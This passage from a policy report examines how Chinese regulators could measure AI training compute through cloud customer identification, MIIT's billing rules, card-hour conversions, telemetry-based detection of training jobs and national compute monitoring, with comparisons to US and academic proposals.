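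The stated purpose is the weakest part of the scheme. Egan and Heim concede that providers would struggle to verify it, partly because some cloud services technically prevent the provider from seeing a customer's data. They suggest looking at the type of cluster, how its chips connect and how many hours they run. They also warn that customers might split a large project to stay below the threshold. They propose that providers share information with each other, though competition law could make this difficult.

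Banking, the model for the scheme, also shows how much reporting rules depend on enforcement. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did little to enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

### The US cloud rule

The US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule on 29 January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024). Each provider would have needed a written, risk-based customer identification programme, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024). Providers would also have had to tell the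 government when foreign persons used their services to train large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity, the law firm Baker Botts noted.

The proposed US rule would have let the commerce secretary restrict or set conditions on customers from particular foreign jurisdictions, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). China's real-name articles contain no such power. The US identity checks would not have covered American customers, so the rule would not have measured training by American developers.

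Commerce took comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024 but seems never to have issued a final one. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in the AGORA database of AI laws still listed it as not enacted in a version based on a copy from March 2025, and there is no clear sign of progress by late 2026. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the proposal implemented two executive orders, one from 2021 on malicious cyber activity and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, so the part of the proposal about AI training lost much of its basis.

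### Duties missing from the Chinese rules

| | Chinese real-name rules | Egan and Heim | US proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | All cloud customers | Customers above a compute threshold | Foreign customers |
| Compute threshold | None | Total FLOP, revised over time | None for identity checks; reports concern large AI models |
| Beneficial owners | No duty on the cloud provider | Provider identifies and verifies them | Provider verifies them |
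| Purpose | No duty to ask | Customer gives an outline; provider watches for a mismatch | Provider reports large AI training by foreign persons |
| End users behind a reseller | Reseller checks its own customers | Provider looks into sublessors where relevant | Foreign resellers also verify customers |
| Risk assessment | Fraud risks only | Provider compares customers with "high-risk" profiles | Written programme based on risk |
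| Reports to the government | Leads about fraud | High-risk customers | Foreign persons training certain large AI models |

China has the widest coverage of the three and the only binding rules, but its rules require the least information about each customer. Unlike the US proposal, they cover domestic AI developers, who matter most for metering China's own training.

Chinese lawmakers have already imposed versions of the missing duties on other businesses through the fraud law. The law requires banks to identify beneficial owners, and it requires companies that distribute mobile apps to verify what an app does and what it is for. Phone companies must assess the risk of customers who buy SIM cards for connected devices such as cars and meters, and limit where those cards work.

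Under the SIM card rules, a business that buys these cards and sells devices containing them must verify the final users and send their names, along with its sales and stock figures, to the phone company that issued the numbers. Article 21 has no similar requirement for a company that resells cloud capacity.

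## What does a provider's billing record show about a training job?

The law requires providers to learn their customers' names, and providers measure usage so they can charge for it. The type of chip and the hours on a bill are enough to estimate how large a training job the customer could have run, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the customer trained a model at all.

### MIIT's billing notice

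MIIT now regulates part of this measurement through its billing notice of December 2026, which it signed on 24 September. The notice lists what data centre companies must count correctly when they bill for newer services.

| Service | What the company has to count |
|---|---|
| Cloud servers | Running time; traffic over the public internet |
| Cloud storage | Storage capacity; number of read and write requests |
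| AI compute | Card-hours or core-hours; tokens, when a customer uses a large model |
| Supercomputing | Time on computing nodes; related network and storage use |

A core-hour is the use of one processor core for one hour, and a single chip can have many cores. For a developer who rents a cluster to train a model, the relevant billing entry is the card-hour. Tokens appear on the bills of people who use finished models.

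MIIT's stated purpose is fair billing. In an explanation published the same day, the ministry says that billing has become complicated as cloud, compute and token services have grown, and that customers have a right to know what they are paying for. Its two examples of bills that tend to cause disputes are those for AI agents in the cloud, where a company combines several kinds of charge, and those for long conversations with a model. Bills for long conversations are hard for a customer to check because the model usually processes the earlier messages again at each turn, so the token count climbs quickly.

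To settle such disputes, MIIT wants itemised bills that show the service specification, usage details and a cost breakdown. For a rented cluster, the specification would presumably include the type of chip, so the bill would hold most of what a regulator needs to estimate the customer's compute. Companies also have to set rules for how they store billing data, though the notice has no minimum storage period.

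Provincial communications administrations must routinely monitor billing, and can do so through a monitoring platform, spot tests or company reports. They look for inaccurate bills, departures from the billing rules and disputes that involve many customers. If a company evades this supervision or its faulty billing harms customers, officials can summon its managers, criticise it publicly or order it to fix the problem by a deadline. They can also add it to the telecom blacklists if the breach meets the legal conditions.

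None of this requires a company to report a customer's training job, or even that a customer has rented a very large cluster. MIIT lets each province choose its method, and how much the province learns will depend on that choice. A platform that collected itemised bills from every provider would have most of what is needed to meter compute. A spot test would cover only a few bills, and a company's report could consist only of error rates and complaint numbers.

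### The testing standards and their coverage

MIIT tells companies to apply a series of standards whose title translates as "technical requirements and test methods for testing the billing of internet data centre services". Tests of this kind generally compare the bill with a known amount of usage. For example, a tester could run eight chips for ten hours and check whether the bill comes to 80 card-hours. This shows whether the billing is accurate, but not what customers use the chips for.

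The Telecom Billing Testing and Lightning Protection Testing Management Office coordinates work on the standards and helps companies verify that they meet them. Each company has to form a working group under a senior manager, check its own billing system, fix any faults and report on its progress.

Coverage is still patchy for computing services, which matter most for training. MIIT wants companies to speed up use of the standards for cloud servers and storage in all "availability zones", the separate groups of data centres into which a cloud provider divides each region. For computing services, it asks only for "typical regions" (典型区域) at first, with full coverage to follow gradually. It doesn't name these regions or set a date for full coverage.

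The ministry's first practical trials, held in August 2026 in Beijing, Zhejiang, Anhui and Guizhou, also concerned finished models. They covered token billing, and officials checked token counts and looked for billing problems. A regulator could learn a good deal about chatbot use from these checks, but very little about who is training models.

In the notice, MIIT says it wants the industry to explore a "scientific and unified" billing unit for data centre services. CAICT describes the card-hour as a standard unit for measuring and trading AI compute, but the amount of compute it represents depends on the chip. Regulators would therefore have to convert training usage before adding it up across different chips, unless the industry adopted a unit that reflected computing power.

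### Converting FLOP into card-hours

The conversion needs the size of the training job, the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, which is the share of the peak that the job achieves in practice:

card-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. An example is a training job of 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times the size of DeepSeek-V3's, running at an assumed 40% utilisation on chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. That peak is the usual figure for 16-bit calculations on Nvidia's H100 and on the H800 that DeepSeek used.

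1. Each chip performs about 396 trillion FLOP per second (989 trillion × 0.4).
2. In an hour it performs about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (396 trillion × 3,600).
3. The job therefore takes about 7 million card-hours (10²⁵ ÷ 1.42 × 10¹⁸).
4. On 10,000 chips, that is about 702 hours, or 29 days.

Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. Its peak in the same number format is about 148 trillion FLOP per second, so the same job needs nearly seven times as many card-hours.

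| | H100 or H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP per second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion |
| FLOP per card-hour at 40% utilisation | 1.42 × 10¹⁸ | 2.13 × 10¹⁷ |
| Card-hours for 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 million | 47 million |
| Time on 10,000 chips | 29 days | 196 days |
| Chips needed to finish in 29 days | 10,000 | About 67,000 |

If a regulator set a limit of 10 million card-hours, a developer could complete this job on H100s without exceeding it, but a developer using H20s would exceed it after about a fifth of the work.

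The same formula works for Huawei's Ascend chips, but a regulator would need each chip's peak speed and a realistic utilisation rate, and that rate may differ from the one for Nvidia's chips. The number of cards can also be ambiguous, because the Ascend 910C combines two processors in one package, which a provider could reasonably count as one card or two.

DeepSeek-V3 allows a rough check of the method, because both its compute and its chip-hours are known. At 40% utilisation, its 2.788 million H800 hours convert to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule of thumb based on model size and training data gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimate from hours is about 20% too high because DeepSeek's actual utilisation works out at about 33% of the 16-bit peak. The method is accurate enough to distinguish a job of this size from one ten times larger, but not to settle a dispute about a job just above a legal limit.

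The number format adds some uncertainty. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the H800's peak is about twice as high. To set a firm ceiling on what a customer could have done, a regulator would have to assume the fastest format that is useful for training and 100% utilisation, which no real job gets close to. On those assumptions, 10²⁵ FLOP would take 1.4 million H100 hours. The regulator could therefore tell from the bill that a customer who rented fewer hours can't have done that much training on those chips alone.

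Different assumptions about a chip's peak speed can change the result considerably. Heim and colleagues calculate that a job of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the same job would need only about 38,000. Their figure implies a peak of around 630 trillion, which seems too low for the standard data centre version of the chip. To get consistent estimates from different providers, a Chinese regulator would have to publish one table of peak speeds and utilisation rates for all of them to use.

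### What other records add to the bill

Heim and colleagues call the calculation above a theoretical compute budget. They contrast it with an empirical estimate, for which the provider measures what the chips actually did.

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023), Heim and Egan told the US Commerce Department that controls based on billing data would require no new trade-offs with privacy. They were writing about foreign access to American clouds, but Chinese providers have to bill for the same things.

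Heim and colleagues reviewed privacy policies and other public information from large and small providers, and interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024. They sort the available records by how closely each describes the customer's work.

| Record | Examples | Do providers already have it? | Use to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours | Yes | Ceiling on compute; first clue to the type of work |
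| Cluster data | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, to keep the cluster running | Whether machines are busy and working together |
| Server data | How hard the chips and their memory are working | Some do | Closer estimate of compute; training or inference |
| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | No | What the customer is training |

Customers can do little to alter the billing data. The other records, of power draw and chip activity, have limitations. Power draw rises when a chip is busy, but not in proportion to the work it does, so the provider has to calibrate each type of chip. Counters on the chip record the instructions it carries out, but a provider may need the manufacturer's software to read them. Even perfect counts give only an upper limit on the operations in a training job, because some of those counted may belong to other work.

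Traffic between servers is especially useful. Two groups of chips that exchange large amounts of data are probably working on the same job, and two that never communicate probably aren't. The provider can learn this without reading the data. Traffic in and out of the cluster can also indicate whether machines elsewhere are taking part.

Most of the research that Heim and colleagues draw on comes from American companies, but some comes from Alibaba, China's largest cloud provider. Alibaba has published a public data set and research on how customers' jobs use its AI clusters. It collected the information to run its clusters more efficiently, but the work gave it at least some experience of analysing jobs from their outward behaviour.

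For deciding what kind of job a customer is running, Heim and colleagues suggest a procedure that starts from the bill:

1. The provider lists the clusters it offers that are large and fast enough to train a leading model. There may be only a few types.
2. It runs or simulates known jobs on each type, and records the power, traffic and chip activity they produce.
3. It uses these recordings to set thresholds or train software that can recognise each kind of job.
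4. When a customer rents one of these clusters, the provider verifies its identity and asks what the cluster is for.
5. It compares the answer with the automatic classification and investigates if the two disagree or the software is unsure.

The order keeps the number of investigations down because few customers would rent a cluster from the provider's list. The recordings would need regular updates because developers change their methods and each new generation of chips behaves differently.

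### Telling training from inference

Training and inference put different demands on a chip. Inference needs only a forward pass, in which the model calculates an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which traces the error back to each parameter and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and then updates the parameters. Three studies from 2026 tested whether an observer can distinguish training from inference without seeing the customer's code or data.

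The method a cloud provider could most easily adopt is from Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips routinely supply, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, each taken once a second. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the customer's job. More detailed profiling tools can make a job take more than ten times as long, which no customer would accept.

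Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop part to the B200 used in data centres. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference, and the rest were other work such as scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They trained a classifier of 400 decision trees to identify the training runs. It was right 98.2% of the time, finding 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others. The classifier worked almost as well with five seconds of readings as with thirty.

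A false-positive rate of 3% would be a problem on a busy cloud. Suppose a provider has 100 training jobs and 10,000 other jobs. The classifier would find 99 of the training jobs but also flag about 306 of the others, so three out of four alerts would be wrong. The provider could require stronger evidence before raising an alert, but it would then miss more training jobs. Checking only large clusters, as Heim and colleagues propose, would work better because training is a much bigger share of the jobs there.

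The experiments were also much smaller than the jobs a regulator would care about, with no run using more than eight chips. On a data centre chip it had not seen before, the classifier was usually more than 90% accurate if it had been trained on other data centre chips, but often less than 50% accurate if it had been trained only on consumer chips. All the chips came from Nvidia, so a Chinese provider would have to repeat the work for Huawei's. Accuracy also dropped to between 43% and 87% on the hardest kinds of deliberately disguised work.

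These readings come from software on the server. A cloud customer normally can't tamper with the provider's records, but a company that owns its chips controls the whole system. For Alibaba's or ByteDance's own training, a regulator would have to trust the company's numbers or take independent measurements.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried independent measurement by clamping a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and sampling the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The parameter update was the easiest part of training to spot. Power draw briefly dips during the update, apparently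 because it depends more on the speed of the chip's memory than on arithmetic.

This is strong evidence that training leaves a physical trace, but the equipment is very different from a billing system. An inspector would need access to the hardware and a way to protect each probe from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, with models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, far smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

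Measuring the power of a whole building would need far fewer instruments. In large training jobs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected training by tracking this rhythm as it sped up or slowed down. From five minutes of data, their method detected at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, far more than electricity billing requires.

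Kimpson and colleagues used only simulated power data, so their result suggests that detection should be possible but doesn't show that it works in a real data centre. Their simulation also fits a developer's own site better than a public cloud, because one job uses 90% of the computing power. A cloud data centre may have many customers behind one meter, and the readings wouldn't show whose job is producing the rhythm. Other work with a similar cycle would also trigger the detector. With a 1% false alarm rate for each five-minute period, a building that only ran chatbots would cause about three false alarms a day, though combining readings over a longer period can reduce this.

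Based on these studies, a cloud provider could probably recognise ordinary training on a large rented cluster if it tried. The studies don't establish an error rate for Chinese clouds, and MIIT's billing notice doesn't require providers to look for training jobs.

### Idle chips and leased servers

A bill may include card-hours when the chips were idle. Cloud companies rent out some machines on demand, by the second or the hour, and reserve others for days or months at a time. A customer with a reservation normally pays whether or not it uses the chips. A customer that reserved 10,000 H100s for 90 days would owe for 21.6 million card-hours, or about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. If it ran the 29-day job from the earlier example and then left the chips idle, an estimate based on the bill would be three times the job's actual size.

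Experiments, failed runs and tests of the finished model also use up card-hours, so a high total is only a reason to look at power or chip activity. A low total, however, proves that no large job ran with that provider. MIIT's notice refers to the "consumption" of card-hours without explaining how a company should count hours that the customer reserved but didn't use. Billing for those hours depends on the contract, but to meter use, the provider would have to record reserved and active hours separately.

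Newer ways of charging could make the bill even less informative. CAICT reports that some companies that offer AI applications sell "compute beans" (算力豆), which customers spend on tasks such as rendering a video. The bill for such a task shows the price of the result. The company must still know how many chips it used, but that figure might appear only in its internal records.

Leasing out a whole server can also limit what the provider can measure. On an ordinary cloud server, the provider runs a layer of software underneath the customer's that divides up the hardware and can monitor it. On a "bare-metal" server, the customer is responsible for all the software. The provider still controls the network, according to Heim and colleagues, and can measure power from outside if it runs the building. But it may be unable to get the nine chip readings that Rahman and Tajdari used, because those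 come from software that the customer now controls.

A compute lessor that puts its servers in someone else's data centre has even less information. It knows how many machines it leased and for how long, which is enough to calculate the most compute a customer could have used. The data centre operator has the power readings, and a telecom carrier may have the traffic data. All three would have to combine their records to learn as much as one large cloud provider could alone.

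### Reinforcement learning

Training and inference are harder to distinguish than the classification studies suggest, because developers now do a substantial part of their training by reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers to a problem, which is inference, and a program or another model scores them. The developer's software then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats. The scoring works well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

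Producing the answers that a model trains on is inference, and it can take up much of the compute. Developers often give this work to one group of chips while another group updates the parameters. A classifier that examined the chips one at a time could therefore mistake many of those in a large training job for chips running a chatbot, even though it correctly detected that each was doing inference.

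The recent studies offer little help with identifying reinforcement learning. Gargiulo and Kulp tested three other ways of training, and Rahman and Tajdari don't list reinforcement learning among their training runs. Kimpson and colleagues look for a steady rhythm that comes from chips all working in step, which needn't happen while a model is generating answers of different lengths. Traffic within the cluster might be a better clue, because the chips that generate the answers repeatedly need new copies of the parameters, but a provider would have to test this.

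Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to estimate training compute from a bill. The rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token covers two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass, but generating a token takes only about two. Generation also tends to use chips less efficiently than ordinary training, so an assumed utilisation of 40% could be much too high. The card-hours on the bill would still give a valid ceiling, but the true figure might be far below it. To compare that figure with a legal limit, the rule would have to state whether answers generated during training count towards the total.

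### One project on several bills

A bill covers one customer at one provider. A developer may rent from several clouds for ordinary reasons such as price or a shortage of chips, and several companies may work on the same model. Each bill could then be accurate without showing the size of the whole project.

Heim and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward for a provider to recognise a training job that runs across several of its own data centres, since it has all the records. They expect much more difficulty when a job is split between providers, because each has only its own records and has commercial reasons to keep them private. They think the problem is somewhat smaller for the largest jobs, because few companies have enough chips to run them. They also recommend that providers record the rate at which a customer uses compute as well as the total, since a very high rate over a short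 period can be a reason to ask questions even if the total is modest.

Heim and Egan suggest that cloud providers could use private set intersection to find customers who are close to a compute threshold at one company and also use a lot of compute at another. The technique uses encryption to let two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. For smaller amounts of usage, Heim and Egan propose that the US government collect regional totals from cloud companies every six months to detect unusual changes.

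A Chinese regulator with bills from all the large clouds could add up each company's card-hours, adjusted for chip type, under its Unified Social Credit Code. Even with ownership records for corporate groups, the regulator would miss any link that exists only in a private contract. MIIT's billing notice does not set up such a tally. Each provincial administration supervises the companies registered in its own province, and MIIT has not told them to collect itemised bills or combine one customer's usage across providers.

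## What does the Chinese state already measure?

Besides regulating bills, MIIT has a national register of computing facilities and a monitoring system that all 31 provincial-level regions had joined by September 2026. As far as is publicly known, the national data describe facilities and capacity but don't identify customers or training jobs. At least one city, Xiamen, has drawn up a specification for daily reports on each customer.

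### Surveys of computing facilities

CAICT has been building the national system, the China Computing Platform, with companies since 2017 under MIIT's guidance. Officials use it to register computing facilities and gather monitoring data, and companies can rent compute through its online marketplace.

MIIT ran a survey of computing resources for 2024 through the provinces. Shanghai's industry commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) began the city's part with a notice, *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025). The notice required data centre companies to enter every facility larger than 100 standard racks in the platform's registration system within one week.

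A standard rack here means 2.5 kilowatts of power, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts. That is enough for only about 200 H100s, at about 1.25 kilowatts a chip as in the Amazon example at the start. DeepSeek-V3's 2,048 chips would need roughly ten times as much power. A data centre that can house a large training job should therefore be on the register, if its owner complied.

Within months, the National Development and Reform Commission, MIIT and the National Data Administration jointly launched a second survey. In Shanghai, the industry commission again collected the data, under its *关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025). It addressed the notice to telecom carriers, cloud companies and companies that run computing facilities, and asked about finished, under-construction and planned facilities.

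The second survey came much closer to counting AI compute. Companies had to report their computing power, their number of chips and the share of those chips made in China. They also reported how full their racks were, their investment, their energy efficiency and their share of green electricity. All figures had to be as of midnight on 31 March 2025.

Rack occupancy measures how much of the rack space holds equipment, not how much that equipment is used, so a rack full of idle servers counts as occupied. Neither Shanghai notice calls for data on who rents the servers.

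The commission wanted the 2025 returns on stamped paper, in two copies, with an electronic version on a USB stick. Filing this way can work for a yearly count of buildings, but it is far too slow for tracking training jobs that last a month or two.

### Automated monitoring

In January 2026 MIIT ordered the provinces to replace this kind of reporting with automated monitoring. By the end of the year, the system was to collect data on computing resources from all 31 provincial-level regions and from "key computing companies" (重点算力企业), according to the state broadcaster CCTV (2026). The regions and companies were to connect through the China Computing Platform in two batches. MIIT also asked for a way to check data quality and for better analysis of the results.

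The provinces joined the national computing power platform faster than planned. Zhu (2025), in *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*, reported that the first ten had connected in August 2025 and that the rest were expected by 2028. In September 2026, He Baohong, chief engineer of CAICT, said all 31 were connected.

A province counts as connected when its platform exchanges data with the national one, though some of its facilities may still report by hand or not at all. The September announcements also gave no number for the key companies, which matter more for AI training than most provincial platforms.

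It isn't publicly clear which companies count as key, which indicators they send or how often. Neither CCTV's report nor 李's (2026) article about the notice in the newspaper Securities Daily covers these points. The phrase "computing resource data" suggests information about supply, such as the number of chips and how many are free. MIIT's stated aim suggests the same, since regions and companies are meant to use the results to adjust what they build and match it better with demand.

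The platform has accumulated "billions" of monitoring records, but these could have come from monitoring whole facilities and don't show that MIIT follows what each chip is doing. Readings once a minute from 5,000 buildings would produce 2.6 billion records a year. China's AI capacity in mid-2026 was equal to about 2.2 million H100s, and hourly readings from that many chips would produce about 19 billion records a year.

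The marketplace is another possible source of information. The financial news service Cailianshe (2026) reported that more than 10,000 companies had registered as users by September 2026 and that over 200 suppliers were selling compute there. The marketplace's operator presumably knows who placed each order. But a developer that needs thousands of chips can go directly to a cloud provider, and the January notice, as reported, does not require it to use the marketplace.

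### Daily customer reports in Xiamen

Xiamen, a city in Fujian province, has a platform for allocating compute among local users. The platform's *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025) specifies the data that computing centres send to it every day.

| Subject | What the computing centre sends |
|---|---|
| Each AI chip | Identifier, server, brand, model and computing power |
| Each customer | Company name, Unified Social Credit Code and industry |
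| Capacity rented by each customer | Daily total, divided into Chinese and Nvidia chips |
| Activity of each customer | Hourly utilisation of AI chips, their memory, ordinary processors, storage and network |
| The centre as a whole | Capacity sold and unsold, number of customers, new customers that month |

These reports combine a customer's identity with the amount of compute it rents, which the national surveys don't do. Suppose a company rented 2,048 H800 chips in Xiamen for eight weeks, as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. The daily report would show its name and registration code next to about 2,025 petaFLOPS of Nvidia capacity (a petaFLOPS is a million billion operations per second). If the chips ran at 33% of their peak, an official could multiply capacity, time and utilisation to get about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the amount used to train V3.

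The official would have to assume the 33%, because the specification calls for a chip utilisation rate without defining it. Monitoring software usually reports the share of time a chip is doing anything, which can be close to 100% while the chip performs a third of the operations it is capable of. The official could still use the reported rate to tell a busy cluster from one that a customer has reserved and left idle.

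The daily report has no field for a training job, so one large job and twenty small ones could produce the same figures. Hourly averages are also too coarse to show the one-second rhythm of a large training job. High utilisation that barely changes for weeks would be a useful hint of training, because demand for a chatbot usually falls at night.

The specification has a separate interface for contract information, with a table of codes for different applications. The city may therefore learn what a customer said it wanted the compute for, though that claim would be hard to verify.

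Xiamen's scheme may be unusual. The specification is a first version from November 2025, and it doesn't prove that every local centre sends the data. It is unclear whether centres have to join or whether the city passes customer names to MIIT. Each report has a fixed label describing the computing resources as "public", so the scheme probably excludes clusters that companies keep for themselves. The specification does show that a local government considers daily reporting on named customers technically feasible, and that the data would fit into a fairly short list of fields.

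### The interconnection scheme

MIIT has a second national project, which is easy to confuse with the monitoring system. It is meant to connect computing centres so that a customer can find free capacity anywhere in the country and move work there. The project is based on MIIT's May 2025 action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*.

The plan covers "public computing resources" (公共算力资源) but doesn't define them. Its expected participants include cloud companies, carriers and data centre operators, so "public" presumably means capacity offered to outside users, whoever owns it. In a June 2025 explanation, MIIT's Information and Communications Administration Bureau listed the problems the plan should solve: much of the existing capacity is unused, centres with different chips work badly together, and supply is often in the wrong place.

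Every public computing resource is to get a standard identifier. The code records the resource's owner, industry, location, type and specification, but not its buyer. Companies are to use the same code when they register, connect, measure and sell capacity.

The platforms that handle the identifiers form three tiers:

- A national node assigns the identifiers and monitors how the whole network is running.
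- Regional nodes register resources, help to direct work between centres and monitor data. MIIT had approved 17 of them by June 2026.
- Industry nodes gather capacity for one sector, such as manufacturing, and connect to a regional node.

Shanghai's notice on industry nodes (2026) requires companies to have a telecom licence to operate a node, but exempts public institutions. The application goes first to the industry commission and the city's telecom regulator, and then MIIT makes the final assessment. The licence requirement ties the new network to the licensing system, at least where companies run the nodes.

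The scheme could eventually produce much better information about training than the monitoring system does. MIIT wants the network to direct single tasks that use 10,000 chips, and to let clusters with different kinds of chips train one model together. Software that assigns 10,000 chips to a task has to track how many chips the task needs and when it ends, so the network's operator would have records of jobs as well as capacity.

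Those records would cover only work that customers send through the network. A developer that signs a long lease for a whole cluster does not need a service that looks for idle chips elsewhere. The largest training jobs are the least likely to use the network, because their chips must be close together.

MIIT wants interconnection to serve regulation as well as efficiency. It tells government bodies, near the end of the plan, to use interconnection to modernise their regulatory capability (监管能力现代化). It gives no details, and none of the plan's tasks concerns the size or purpose of a training job.

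### What suppliers in Shanghai agree to report

In June 2026, Shanghai's data bureau and telecom regulator invited companies to become partners of the city's compute platforms. Under their notice, *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), organisations could apply as compute suppliers, users or platform builders.

A supplier promises to connect to the platforms, provide a stable service to users in the city and report data "such as" the type and scale of its computing resources. That wording could cover other items, but the call doesn't mention customer names, card-hours or training jobs. The partnership normally lasts at least a year.

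Joining is voluntary under the Shanghai call. Companies apply, officials and experts assess the applications, and the city offers successful applicants introductions to customers and possibly money. The national plan also describes interconnection as led by the market and promoted by the government. But it set 2026 as the date for connecting the public resources of the country's leading computing companies, so a large cloud provider may find it awkward to stay out.

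Users have to tell the city more about their purpose than suppliers do. An organisation that applies as a user must have a clear need for compute and a plan for its research or application. A know-your-customer scheme would also ask for a purpose, but here users volunteer it in the hope of support, so a developer that can pay for its own cluster has little reason to apply.

### One cluster in the national total

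CCTV reported that Zhong Zhihong, MIIT's chief engineer, put China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, up 177% from a year earlier. One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second, or 1,000 petaFLOPS. The increase is consistent with the 788 EFLOPS that Zhu reported for June 2025.

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, has a capacity of about 9.9 EFLOPS, or 0.45% of the national total. The comparison is fair only if both figures use the same number format. The chip's peak is for 16-bit arithmetic, and the newspaper Economic Information Daily (2026) also gives the official total in a 16-bit format, FP16.

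| Cluster | Capacity | Share of 2,185 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 chips (DeepSeek-V3) | 2.0 EFLOPS | 0.09% |
| 10,000 chips | 9.9 EFLOPS | 0.45% |
| 100,000 chips | 99 EFLOPS | 4.5% |

The last row is plausible, since MIIT plans for clusters of 100,000 chips and more, according to the newspaper Securities Times. But nobody could detect a training job on such a cluster from the national total. The total measures what the installed chips could do at full speed, so it stays the same whether they are used to train a model, used to answer questions or switched off.

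It would not reliably reveal a new cluster either. The total grew by an average of almost 4 EFLOPS a day in the year to June 2026, so 10,000 new chips amount to less than three days of growth at that rate. A single developer's work is also too small to notice in the total, since all of China's AI chips together could in theory finish the earlier example of a 10²⁵ FLOP job in a little over three hours at 40% utilisation.

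Local totals are more revealing. By 2027, Chongqing, a very large city in the southwest, aims to have 100 EFLOPS of AI capacity that it can allocate, according to its *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026). A cluster of 10,000 chips would be about a tenth of that, but it might be nearly all the capacity in a single facility's record. A regulator looking for places that can run large training jobs would learn much more from the facility register than from any total.

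MIIT's statistics also cover use. 李 reported that customers had used 1.407 billion card-hours of public AI computing services by December 2025. DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours would be about 0.2% of that. Someone must have added up or estimated card-hours across many providers, so a national count in the unit that appears on customers' bills seems possible, though such a total doesn't help find an individual customer.

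### How good are the figures?

Officials have been fairly open about the weaknesses of their data. Xinhua's report from the computing conference where CAICT announced the 31 connections listed "unclear resource totals" (资源底数不清) and delayed monitoring among the problems China had faced as it built more capacity. He Baohong said the new system makes it possible to establish the totals and monitor operations. MIIT and CAICT built the system, so this is a claim about their own work, and they have not published an error rate or an audit to support it.

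The growth figures are also hard to interpret. MLex's *China urges breakthroughs in AI chip, computing power as government sharpens policy* (2026) quotes an MIIT vice minister's figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for 2025. If that was the total at the end of the year, capacity doubled in the second half of 2025 and then grew by 37% in the first half of 2026. Companies may have installed chips at those rates, but the provinces were also joining the platform in the same period, so some of the growth could come from facilities that officials had not counted before.

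MLex describes the 1,590 EFLOPS as the capacity of domestic AI chips. This is probably a misunderstanding, because the figure fits neatly between the two totals for all AI chips. If MLex is correct, the total for 2025 would have been considerably higher, because it would also include the Nvidia chips in Chinese data centres.

The card-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with the market size 李 reported, which was over 130 billion yuan for AI computing services. Dividing that by 1.407 billion card-hours gives about 92 yuan, or 13 US dollars, for each hour on one chip, but in 2025 an H100 could be rented for a few dollars an hour. The two figures probably cover different services or periods, and the card-hours may represent only part of the rented market.

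The totals also depend on definitions. When a chip's computing power is given as a range, Xiamen asks centres to enter the highest value, but its specification doesn't say which number format to use. Two centres with identical chips could report capacities that differ by a factor of two if one used the 8-bit peak and the other the 16-bit peak. A regulator could correct this with the chip's model name, which Xiamen also collects, but not if it received only a provincial total.

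MIIT is still working on common standards. A draft guide from October 2025 included plans for more than 50 new or revised standards by 2027, some of them for computing platforms and interconnection, according to LexisNexis' *MIIT Seeks Comments on Guide for the Development of a System* (2025). Nearly a year later, Zhong Zhihong promised to speed up work on the guide.

Companies have some reason to report carefully. In the 2025 survey, Shanghai made them responsible for their figures, generally barred later changes and said it would trace errors to whoever made them. It also forbade companies to leak or sell the survey data. This protects commercial secrets but prevents outside researchers from comparing the national total with the returns behind it.

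### Several agencies, several lists

Responsibility for all this information is divided. Shanghai alone has at least five channels through which the authorities collect data about computing facilities.

| Channel | Authorities in Shanghai | Main content |
|---|---|---|
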